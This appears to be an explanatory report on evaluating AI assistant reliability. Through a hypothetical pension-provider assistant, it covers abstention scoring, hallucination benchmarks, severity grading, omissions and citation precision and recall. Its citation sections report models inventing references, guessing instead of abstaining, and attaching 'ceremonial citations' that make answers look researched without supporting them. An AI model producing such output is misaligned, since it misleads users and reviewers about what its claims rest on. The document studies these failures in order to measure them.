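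On the 1,000-question quiz, X scores 500 and Y scores 750 with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, X scores −300 and Y scores −50. Y stays 250 points ahead whatever the penalty, because both systems gave 100 wrong answers. But at 9 points, a system that refused every question would beat them both with a score of zero. Y got 89.5% of its answers right, just below the 90% needed to break even at this penalty. Either system might have abstained more often if its instructions had stated the threshold, so it's unfair to apply a heavy penalty afterwards and conclude that the system is useless.

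An organisation can choose the threshold *t* by deciding how many good answers it would give up to avoid one bad one. It might choose 90% for questions about transfer deadlines and a lower value for questions about where to find a form.

The comparison of Models A and B is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much benchmark scores shape the behaviour of commercial models. Training experiments give the argument some support. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its stated confidence less reliable and increases its errors on other kinds of problem. They had models state their confidence and added a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and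 0.09 if given with 30%. Both accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence improved.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. In September 2026, before the benchmark version changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

### Quizzes, summaries, conversations and real traffic

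A closed-book quiz like AA-Omniscience measures how well a model answers without documents and whether it declines to answer instead of guessing. The pension assistant has documents to work from, so the quiz score is a poor guide to how often it will mislead members. The score may still matter when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that habitually guesses is then more likely to make up a rule.

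Summarisation tests are closer to the assistant's task. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, gives each model a set of articles and asks for a summary of each. A detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The test measures groundedness because the model doesn't need to remember anything.

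CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reproduces a May 2026 snapshot in which the hallucination rate was 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The smallest of the three Claude models had the lowest rate, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will follow documents more faithfully. All four models now have successors.

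Vectara's older figures are not comparable with these because the company has changed its test. The leading models had close scores near the top of the old table, and Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* says Vectara expanded the test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, including longer and more complex ones. The program that detects hallucinations also makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues give the limitations of current detection methods as a reason for their work on Vectara's tests.

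Vectara always supplies the article, so even a perfect score would not rule out errors that start with the pension assistant's search.

Multi-turn tests are harder. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and counts a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. For example, citing a real court case for something the judge never wrote would count. On these questions, which were chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, so these figures shouldn't be taken to represent the best models of late 2026. The rate also depended on a question's position in the conversation, an effect that single-question tests can't measure.

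Samples of real traffic come closest to what users experience. Laboratories have reported hallucination rates from such samples in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. Users' questions don't come with correct answers to check against, so reviewers, or a language model with web access, must research each claim. Some claims will remain unsettled, and the evaluator has to report how many.

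Many real conversations, such as requests to shorten an email or suggest a name for a dog, contain no factual claims, so the hallucination rate depends on whether the denominator includes them. If half of 1,000 sampled conversations contain no factual claims and 50 of the others contain a hallucination, the rate is 5% of all conversations but 10% of those with factual claims. Two laboratories whose users ask for different things could therefore report different rates for equally reliable models. The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of one product on the same sample, which the pension provider can do with its own log.

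## Grading how serious each error is

The pension provider's reviewers graded 6 of the 60 hallucinations critical, 18 major and 36 minor. Those counts mean little unless the reviewers used a written scale.

### Writing the scale

Reviewers will understand labels such as "serious" and "slight" differently. A better scale defines each grade by what could happen to a member who relies on the claim, and gives an example that reviewers can compare new errors with. The provider's scale might look like this.

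| Grade | What could happen to the member | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | She loses money or a right that the provider can't easily restore | The answer gives 30 June as a transfer deadline, but the deadline is 31 May |
| Major | She faces a delay or has to redo something, but the provider can put it right | The answer names the wrong form, so her first payment is late |
| Minor | She is briefly confused at most | The answer uses the form's old name, and a search for that name still finds the form |

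Examples near the border between two grades are the most useful. The assistant told one member that she could cancel a change of retirement date until her first payment, but the limit was 14 days. This error is critical if nobody can reverse the change after 14 days, and major if the provider usually accepts late cancellations. After deciding, the reviewers should add the case and their reason to the scale.

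The scale also needs a rule for unsupported claims. No document confirmed the same answer's claim that the form was on the members' website. If a reviewer finds the form there, the error is minor. If nobody can establish whether the claim is true, it is safer to grade it by the harm it would do if it were false.

Reviewers can easily confuse how much harm an error could do with how big the mistake is, how likely the harm is, or how likely the member is to notice. An error often rates high on one of these and low on another.

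| Error | Size of the mistake | Harm if she relies on it | Likelihood of harm | Would she notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer deadline of 1 June instead of 31 May | One day | She loses the transfer terms | Low, since few members apply on the last day | Probably not |
| Monthly pension of £90,000 instead of £900 | A factor of 100 | Severe, if she gives up her job | Very low | Yes |
| Scheme founded in 1958 instead of 1985 | 27 years | None | None | Probably not |

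The provider should grade each error on harm alone and record its other properties separately. If a single grade combined them, readers could not tell why an error received that grade. Reviewers are also poor judges of whether a member would notice an error, because they already know the right answer.

Grades also depend on what people use the text for. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online tutorial on assessing translations, points out that an error may be critical in one project and minor in another. Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, says even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage. A misplaced decimal point in a pension forecast would be critical, so a provider can't grade errors by type alone.

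### Defects in telephones and errors in translations

Factories graded defects by their consequences long before chatbots existed. *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* (1928) describes one such scheme for telephone equipment in the Bell System, the main American telephone network. The paper calls the percentage of perfect parts "not a very satisfactory yardstick" for complex products, because some defects matter more than others.

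Inspectors sorted defects into four classes. Class A defects made a unit totally unfit for service or could injure someone. Class B included defects that would "probably, but not surely" cause a class A failure, so the grade depended partly on how likely a failure was. Class D defects were small flaws that would not stop the unit working. In one example, classes A to D carried 100, 60, 25 and 5 demerits per defect. Class A accounted for 830 of the 1,427 defects that inspectors found over the reference period, or 58%, but for 83% of the demerits.

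The three names in the pension provider's scale were already in use in military purchasing. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a critical defect as one likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product much less usable, and a minor defect is not likely to do either.

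Translators developed a similar system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in a project funded by the European Union. A reviewer marks each error in a sample of text and records its type and severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default weights as 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A neutral grade, with a weight of 0, covers matters of preference. The penalty is

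penalty points = sum of (number of errors × severity weight × type weight)

The type weight is normally 1, but an organisation can raise it, for example to penalise accuracy errors more than style errors in a contract. The organisation also decides how many points to tolerate. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept 5 points per thousand words, while a buyer of technical help written by users for other users might accept 28. Both buyers can therefore use the same definition of a critical error, even though one is much stricter.

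*LQM* (2026), a newer method for assessing machine translation, still uses the weights 1, 5 and 25 and divides the penalty by the number of words in the translation. Dividing by words is reasonable for translations because the original text largely determines their length. It would be a poor choice for the pension assistant, since padding an answer with harmless sentences would improve its score. Counting penalty points per question avoids this problem.

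There is no correct number of grades. *A Method of Rating Manufactured Product* bases the number on how accurately inspectors can estimate seriousness. One option is to record fine grades and merge them later. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model grades errors from 1 to 4 by their effect on the reader, and the developers then count grades 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major.

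### Support and severity at Abridge

Abridge, which sells software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, describes its internal guidelines in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. Reviewers judge each claim on two separate axes. The support axis has five levels, based on how far the transcript backs the claim. In the table, the examples of a reasonable inference and a contradiction are Abridge's, and the rest are invented.

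| Level of support | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The patient says she takes the tablet every morning | She takes the tablet every morning |
| Reasonable inference | They discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar | She has diabetes |
| Questionable inference | The patient says her cough has kept her off work since Monday | The cough began on Monday |
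| Unmentioned | Nobody mentions allergies | She has no allergies |
| Contradiction | The patient mentions chest pain | She denies chest pain |

The severity axis applies only to claims that lack direct support. An error is major if it would probably worsen care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. It is moderate if it could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and minimal if it has little or no effect. Abridge counts a slightly wrong dose among the most severe errors. An unsupported statement that the patient had already tried painkillers might be moderate, and one that she came by bus would be minimal.

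Rating an error's type and seriousness separately means reviewers don't have to treat every contradiction as dangerous or every inference as harmless. A note that contradicts the patient about the bus does less damage than one that makes a questionable inference about her dose.

Abridge may give an error a lower severity grade if it is easy to spot. This is easier to defend for clinical notes than for pensions, because the clinician who was in the room reviews the draft before filing it, while a pension member asks the assistant because she doesn't know the answer. The guidelines are the company's own account of its practice and include no figures for how many errors fall into each grade.

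### Graded errors in two medical studies

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, published such figures for 450 clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each, mostly to compare instructions for GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

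| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A single hallucination is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A team that worked only on hallucinations would therefore have left most of the major errors in place.

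The study also rated the risk from major errors by combining their consequences with their likelihood, following methods for medical devices. Consequences ranged from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. Likelihood meant how often an error appeared in the notes, not the chance that it would harm a patient. The pension provider's error count already covers how often errors appear, so its reviewers would count frequency twice if they also graded on it.

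The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from instructions used in the company's product.

For their first experiment in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had an open model, LLaMA-70B-Instruct, write 5,543 medical questions with answers from textbook passages. Medically trained reviewers found hallucinations in 19.7% of the answers, under a broad definition that includes irrelevant content.

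The paper's plausibility mark measured relevance to general practice, and 98.8% of the responses received the top mark. The paper infers from this that a non-expert would find nearly all of them believable. But a question about insulin can be highly relevant even if the answer is obviously wrong, so this is weak evidence about whether people would notice the errors.

In the second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models and labelled each answer Good, Okay or Bad. Colelough and colleagues use these labels to measure severity. The share of answers labelled Bad fell from 15.4% for a model with one billion parameters to 4.1% for a larger one with 70 billion, while the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% to 9.3%. The six models that the paper names all have more than one billion parameters, so it is unclear which model the higher figures describe. If both sets of figures cover the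 same answers, at least 5% of the larger model's answers contained a hallucination but were labelled Good or Okay.

Models with fewer hallucinations tended to receive higher usefulness scores. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. With only eight models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no relationship.

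The usefulness score was an average of the same Good, Okay and Bad labels, so the study cannot show whether severity predicts usefulness better than a count of errors. A clinician might also have labelled an answer Bad because it was incomplete, even if nothing in it was false. An organisation that wants to know about harm should ask reviewers about it directly.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose another version of the pension assistant produces 70 hallucinations on the same 400 questions, ten more than the candidate. With the MQM weights, the two versions compare as follows.

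| | Critical | Major | Minor | All errors | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 6 | 18 | 36 | 60 | 6 × 25 + 18 × 5 + 36 × 1 = 276 |
| Rival | 1 | 9 | 60 | 70 | 1 × 25 + 9 × 5 + 60 × 1 = 130 |

The rival makes more errors than the candidate (70 against 60) but is less harmful, with 0.33 penalty points per question against the candidate's 0.69. Weighting all errors equally would reverse this ranking.

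This result doesn't depend on the exact weights. The candidate has 5 more critical errors and 9 more major ones, but 24 fewer minor ones. If a minor error has a weight of 1, the rival is better whenever

5 × (critical weight) + 9 × (major weight) > 24

Weights of 3 and 2 would already be enough, since 15 + 18 = 33.

In closer comparisons, the weights can determine which version scores better. Suppose one version has 2 critical errors, another has 12 major errors, and neither has any others. The MQM weights give them 50 and 60 penalty points, so the version with the critical errors scores better. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets penalties of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. With that ratio, the scores are 60 and 36, so the version with the major errors scores better.

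The usual weights aren't based on measurements of harm. Lommel and colleagues say the steep rise from 1 to 25 reflects increasing risk, which is a reasonable judgement. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. They dropped the critical grade because they expected it to be highly subjective in general translation, and kept the weight of 25 for passages too garbled to mark error by error.

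*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also used stability to compare weights. All the correlations were low, at 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10 and about 0.05 for each of three other sets, including 1, 5 and 25. A stable ranking can also give too little weight to the errors that hurt people.

The Bell System's approach suits a release decision better. Its engineers based the weights on the relative cost of trouble in service, which they estimated from complaints, past faults and their knowledge of the equipment. The pension provider could do the same with its complaint records. If a minor error typically cost £20 in staff time, a major one £100 and a critical one £5,000 in compensation, the weights would be 1, 5 and 250. The candidate would then score 1,626 and the rival 355. Complaint records leave out members who never discover that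 they lost money, so even 250 might be too low.

Any set of severity weights is partly a value judgement, so the provider should calculate the totals with several plausible sets. If the ranking of the versions changes, the decision-maker needs to know that the choice depends on how much worse they consider one kind of harm than another.

### Counting critical errors separately

In a weighted total, fixing many minor errors can outweigh adding a critical one. Suppose engineers revise the candidate and remove 30 minor errors but introduce one more critical error. The total falls from 276 to 271, which looks like progress, although one more answer could now cost a member money.

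The total is also less precise than it looks. The six critical errors supply 150 of the 276 points, so downgrading just one of them to major would remove 20 points, as much as eliminating 20 minor errors. Chance matters too. If errors occur independently, the total would vary from one sample of questions to another with a standard deviation of about

√(6 × 25² + 18 × 5² + 36 × 1²) ≈ 65 points

Nearly 90% of that variance comes from the critical errors, and reviewers' agreement on such rare errors is hard to measure.

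Industrial buyers and translators often leave critical errors out of the total. The Department of Defense reserved the right to inspect every unit for critical defects and to reject a whole batch if it found one. According to Lommel and colleagues, a single critical error automatically fails a translation in many systems. Whatever limit the pension provider sets, it should report the number of critical errors first (6 for the candidate and 1 for the rival), then the points for the remaining errors (126 for the candidate and 105 for the rival). The rival is better on both, so in this case the provider doesn't have to decide how many minor errors equal a critical one.

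### Omissions

Suppose a member asks how to transfer her pension, and the assistant describes the form, the deadline and the address but doesn't mention that by transferring she will permanently lose a guaranteed income. Every claim is true and supported, so the answer contains no hallucination, but the omission could cost her more than any of the errors in the test.

Translation assessors grade omissions on the same scale as other errors. MQM lists omission as a type of accuracy error, and in the instructions reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), reviewers mark missing content using a "missing" label and grade it minor or major. They can do this because the original text shows what the translation should contain. A summary has to leave things out, so Asgari and colleagues counted only clinically relevant omissions. There may be no agreed list of what an answer to a member's question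 should include.

Before the test, experts can list the facts that a good answer to each question must include, such as the loss of the guarantee. Reviewers then check the answer for each fact. The list should be short, because an assistant that had to mention everything relevant would overwhelm the member with warnings.

Ignoring omissions can change which version looks better. Among the set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tested, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and another produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Counting only hallucinations slightly favours the first, even though it made 11 major errors and the second made 2. Lists can also contain both kinds of error. When Colelough and colleagues asked eight models for all the conditions that make metformin unsafe, six left out true conditions or added unsupported ones, and either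 error could harm a patient.

Omissions should have the same definitions of critical, major and minor as hallucinations, since losing a guarantee is equally bad whether the assistant misdescribed it or never mentioned it. The two should still be counted separately, because a hallucination rate divides by the claims an answer makes, an omission rate divides by the facts it should have contained, and the remedies differ. Abridge also keeps them separate. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes automated measures of precision as a proxy for factuality and of recall as a proxy for completeness.

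An abstention should not count as a set of omissions, even though it contains none of the required facts. A member who reads "I don't know, please call us" knows that she still needs an answer, but the member who received the incomplete description of a transfer has no reason to call.

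## Checking whether citations support the claims

The pension assistant attached 1,800 citations to the 2,000 claims in its answers. A citation lets a member check a claim herself only if it leads to a passage that supports the claim. Reviewers can test this with five checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist, and can the member open it? | The link leads to an error page |
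| Is the source about the matter? | A claim about notice periods cites a page on death benefits |
| Does the passage support the whole claim? | The passage gives the notice period but not the condition attached to it |
| Is the source reliable and current? | The citation leads to an old guide |
| Does every claim that needs a citation have one? | The answer gives a cancellation limit and cites nothing |

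All five checks start from a citation except the last, which starts from a claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions and points out that the usual list of links often shows readers only that a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that much.

### Does the source exist?

A language model that writes references from memory can invent a convincing article, with authors, a title and a journal. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, measured how often this happens. They gave 144 academic questions to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, without search access, and asked for a paragraph with references. The models produced 17,443 references under five sets of instructions.

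A program looked for each reference in two databases of academic publications, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored how well it matched the records it found:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A reference scoring 0.85 or more counts as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and one in between as unresolved. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but a year that is off by one scores 0.925, so it counts as existing. A reference with the right title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and is unresolved, because it could be a real article with garbled details or an invented one that resembles a real one.

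With the plainest instructions, 38% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, compared with 24% for GPT-4o, 9% for Qwen and 7% for LLaMA. The best result under any instructions was 47.5%. When the researchers asked for recent publications only, the share fell to 12% for Claude Sonnet and 2% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always gave dates within the requested period, so checking dates and formatting would not have caught the invented references.

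Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 16 of 35 unresolved references were fabricated and only 4 were real. The published fabrication rates are therefore probably too low.

These are older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* is a 2026 test on clinical exam questions. In one condition, about 62% of the journal articles that GPT-5.0 cited passed every check, but only 36% of the books did.

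Searching the web gives a model real pages to cite, but it may still get the link wrong. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link of each. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, often even though it had identified the right article. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page instead of the article.

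The pension provider can rule out invented sources by having its software reject any citation that doesn't match a document in its collection. Reviewers should still open the links from outside the provider's network, because members may need a password for pages that staff can open without one.

### Does the passage support the whole claim?

Reviewers usually grade support on three levels, defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). A citation gives full support if it backs all the information in the statement, partial support if it backs some of the information but the rest is missing or contradicted, and no support if it backs none of it. To decide, the reviewer puts "According to the cited page" before the statement and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence.

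Suppose the assistant writes, "If you joined before 2006, you can retire at 55." A cited passage that contains the same rule fully supports the claim. A passage that says only that some members can retire at 55 partially supports it, because it leaves out which members qualify. A passage about the normal retirement age of 65 doesn't support it, even though it is about the right subject.

Partial support is common enough that counting it as a success or a failure can change the result. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) sorted 234 cited answers from a system built on Vicuna-13B, a small early model. The evidence fully supported 44.4% of the answers, partly supported 24.8% and contradicted 10.7%. In another 12.0% it was irrelevant, and the rest had other faults, such as an unclear answer. The system's success rate is 44% if partial support counts as a failure and 69% if it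 counts as a success. Counting contradictions separately is useful because they usually mean the claim is wrong.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) scored the citations of 14 models separately for working links, relevance and factual support. The researchers, from the accounting firm PwC, gave the models 130 research questions and a web search tool. A program paired each citation in the resulting reports with the sentences it belonged to and tried to open the link. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the specific facts, figures and dates.

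| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
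| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had only one dead link in 2,159, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of the statements attached to them. Checking only whether the links worked would have missed this problem. The figures for the last two models and Pixtral Large are based on less evidence, because these models produced a properly cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

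The support scores are probably somewhat low. There was no grade for partial support, so a sentence with four facts failed if the page lacked one of them. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. This rule would lower the scores of models that cite once per paragraph more than those of models that cite every sentence, so some of the differences in the table may reflect citation style. Onweller and colleagues checked only 50 to 100 of the judging model's decisions by hand.

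In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools for each report. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Working links and relevance stayed above 92%. They suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they read too many. They did not test assistants that cite an organisation's own documents, but a provider that increases the number of passages its assistant receives would be wise to repeat the citation check.

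Medical answers can also cite sources that don't fully support them. SourceCheckup, a study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article about an early version of the study, says there was very little evidence on this question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises the study as finding that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the models retrieved sources before answering.

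### Is the source reliable and current?

A passage can fully support a claim and still mislead the member, as the old guide with its one-month notice period does. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the sources rather than the answers. They put 100 questions to 12 systems, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ordinary Google search, and collected 3,996 web pages. They scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the content (relevance, accuracy and neutrality), and the other five are freshness, clear layout, the website's authority, openness about the page's author and openness about its owner.

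With extra weight on content, GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100 and the other systems scored between 78 and 83. Google's ordinary results came seventh, ahead of the pages that Perplexity and both Gemini 3 models cited. One of the researchers is also affiliated with Gensee AI, whose search tool came third.

The most useful result for the pension provider is that freshness barely correlated with any other measure, so a reviewer can't assume that a respectable source is up to date. The old pension guide, for example, has the right owner and a clear layout, and it was accurate when the provider published it.

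Freshness was also the hardest measure to grade automatically. Jin and colleagues did the grading with a language model they had adjusted to match two graduate students' scores on 45 pages. Its freshness scores still differed from the students' by 0.91 points on average, more than for any other measure. The provider has an easier task because it owns the documents. If it records each document's date and whether a newer version has replaced it, a program can flag every citation to an outdated guide.

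Which sources count as reliable depends on the subject and on who defines the categories. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* tested Microsoft's Copilot on questions about dietary supplements and classed 72.7% of the 3,081 links Copilot cited as unverified. Most of these were blogs and other unregulated medical websites. The paper counted supplement manufacturers' own websites as verified, so a stricter reviewer would have reported an even higher share of unverified links.

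In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about subjects that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources overall, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

### Sourcing in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest human review of AI assistants' sourcing. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities.

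Sourcing was the most common serious problem. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers and significant accuracy issues in 20%. Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

The journalists' examples include failures of all five checks. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced links to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links could make readers think it had quietly removed an article. Perplexity answered a question about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico with a list of nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak. It also used satire as a source without labelling it as satire. In an answer about Vladimir Putin, it named five of his children without citing a source. The Finnish broadcaster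 Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists also know the source material better than almost anyone, so they are well qualified to spot a misused article.

The figures describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% about six months later. Newer figures from the same project are hard to find. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still quotes the 2025 results.

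The sourcing rating combined several faults, including sources that didn't support the answer and missing sources. Answers without direct links accounted for much of Gemini's high figure for poor sourcing. These two faults need different fixes, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Citation precision and recall

Liu and colleagues introduced two measures for this purpose. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that their own citations fully support. For the pension assistant:

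precision = 1,530 supporting citations / 1,800 citations = 85%

recall = 1,340 fully supported claims / 2,000 claims = 67%

An assistant could do well on one measure alone. Citing every document in the collection after every claim would give high recall but very low precision, while making a single correct citation in the whole test would give 100% precision but only 0.05% recall. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, which is 2 × 0.85 × 0.67 / (0.85 + 0.67) = 75% for the pension assistant. The provider should still report both figures, because swapping them would leave F1 unchanged but require a different remedy.

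The assistant's main fault is leaving citations out. In total, 660 claims lacked full support from citations. Only 270 citations failed the check, and the citations that passed all belong to fully supported claims. If each citation belongs to a single claim, at most 270 of the 660 claims have a citation and at least 390 have none. Engineers who saw only the 85% precision might have spent their time correcting citations instead of adding missing ones.

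The test found only 60 hallucinations, so at least 600 of the 660 claims are accurate and have support somewhere in the provider's documents, but the member can't find that support by following the citations. A false claim that repeats an outdated guide, however, counts towards recall if the assistant cites the guide. Recall is therefore a poor substitute for the hallucination rate.

Recall also depends on which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt statements about the system itself and questions to the user. A pension provider might also exempt trivial claims such as "Your pension provides an income in retirement". If 200 of the 2,000 claims were trivial and uncited, exempting them would raise recall to 1,340 / 1,800 = 74% without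 any change to the assistant.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues tested four search products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) on 1,450 queries, and 34 people judged samples of the answers. On average, citation precision was 74.5% and recall was 51.5%. The pension assistant's higher figures are not directly comparable, partly because Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences. They counted a sentence with three facts as fully supported only if its citations covered all three, whereas the provider would score each fact separately.

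They also found that answers people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. This may be because some products copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but left irrelevant sentences in the answers. User ratings therefore can't replace checking the sources.

### Hard cases

Some claims need two sources for full support. Suppose the assistant writes, "Because you joined before 2006, you can retire at the minimum age, which is 55." Document A gives the rule for people who joined before 2006, and document B gives the minimum age. Under Liu and colleagues' method, partial citations like these count towards precision if together they fully support the statement and no single citation does.

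| Sources cited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| A only | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| A, B and a document C that contains the whole rule | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The score in the last row is harsh, because adding an excellent source reduces precision from 100% to 33%. A provider could reasonably decide to count A and B in that row too. A program that judges each citation alone, like the one Onweller and colleagues used, would reject both A and B even in the first row.

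Other claims go further than the text. If the guide requires three months' notice and the member wants to retire on 1 October, the assistant may tell her to send the form by 1 July. The reviewer should accept the citation because the date follows from the notice period, even though the guide doesn't state it. But if the guide warns that the provider "may" return late forms and the assistant writes that it will, the reviewer should reject the citation. Abridge's reviewers distinguish between reasonable and questionable inferences in clinical notes, and the same distinction would work here.

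Quotations need more care because their exact words are part of the claim. In one answer in the news study, Perplexity attributed a quotation about pay cuts to a union leader and cited a BBC article. EBU/BBC found that the article quoted her making much the same point in different words, so it supported the point but not the quotation.

Reviewers can't always read the source. It may be behind a paywall, or its owner may have changed or removed it since the assistant answered. Onweller and colleagues counted a blocked page as a broken link, which is fair for a user who can't open it but doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. Suppose 80 out of 100 citations support their claims, 10 don't and 10 are behind a paywall. Precision is then between 80% and 90%, and the evaluator should report the 10 separately instead of dropping them and reporting 89%.

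For pages that change, the assistant should store the passage it retrieved and the date, so that the reviewer can judge the citation against the text the assistant received. Opening the live page is also useful, since this is what the member will see. If the live page differs from the stored passage, the assistant may have cited the page correctly at the time, but the citation is no longer useful to the member.

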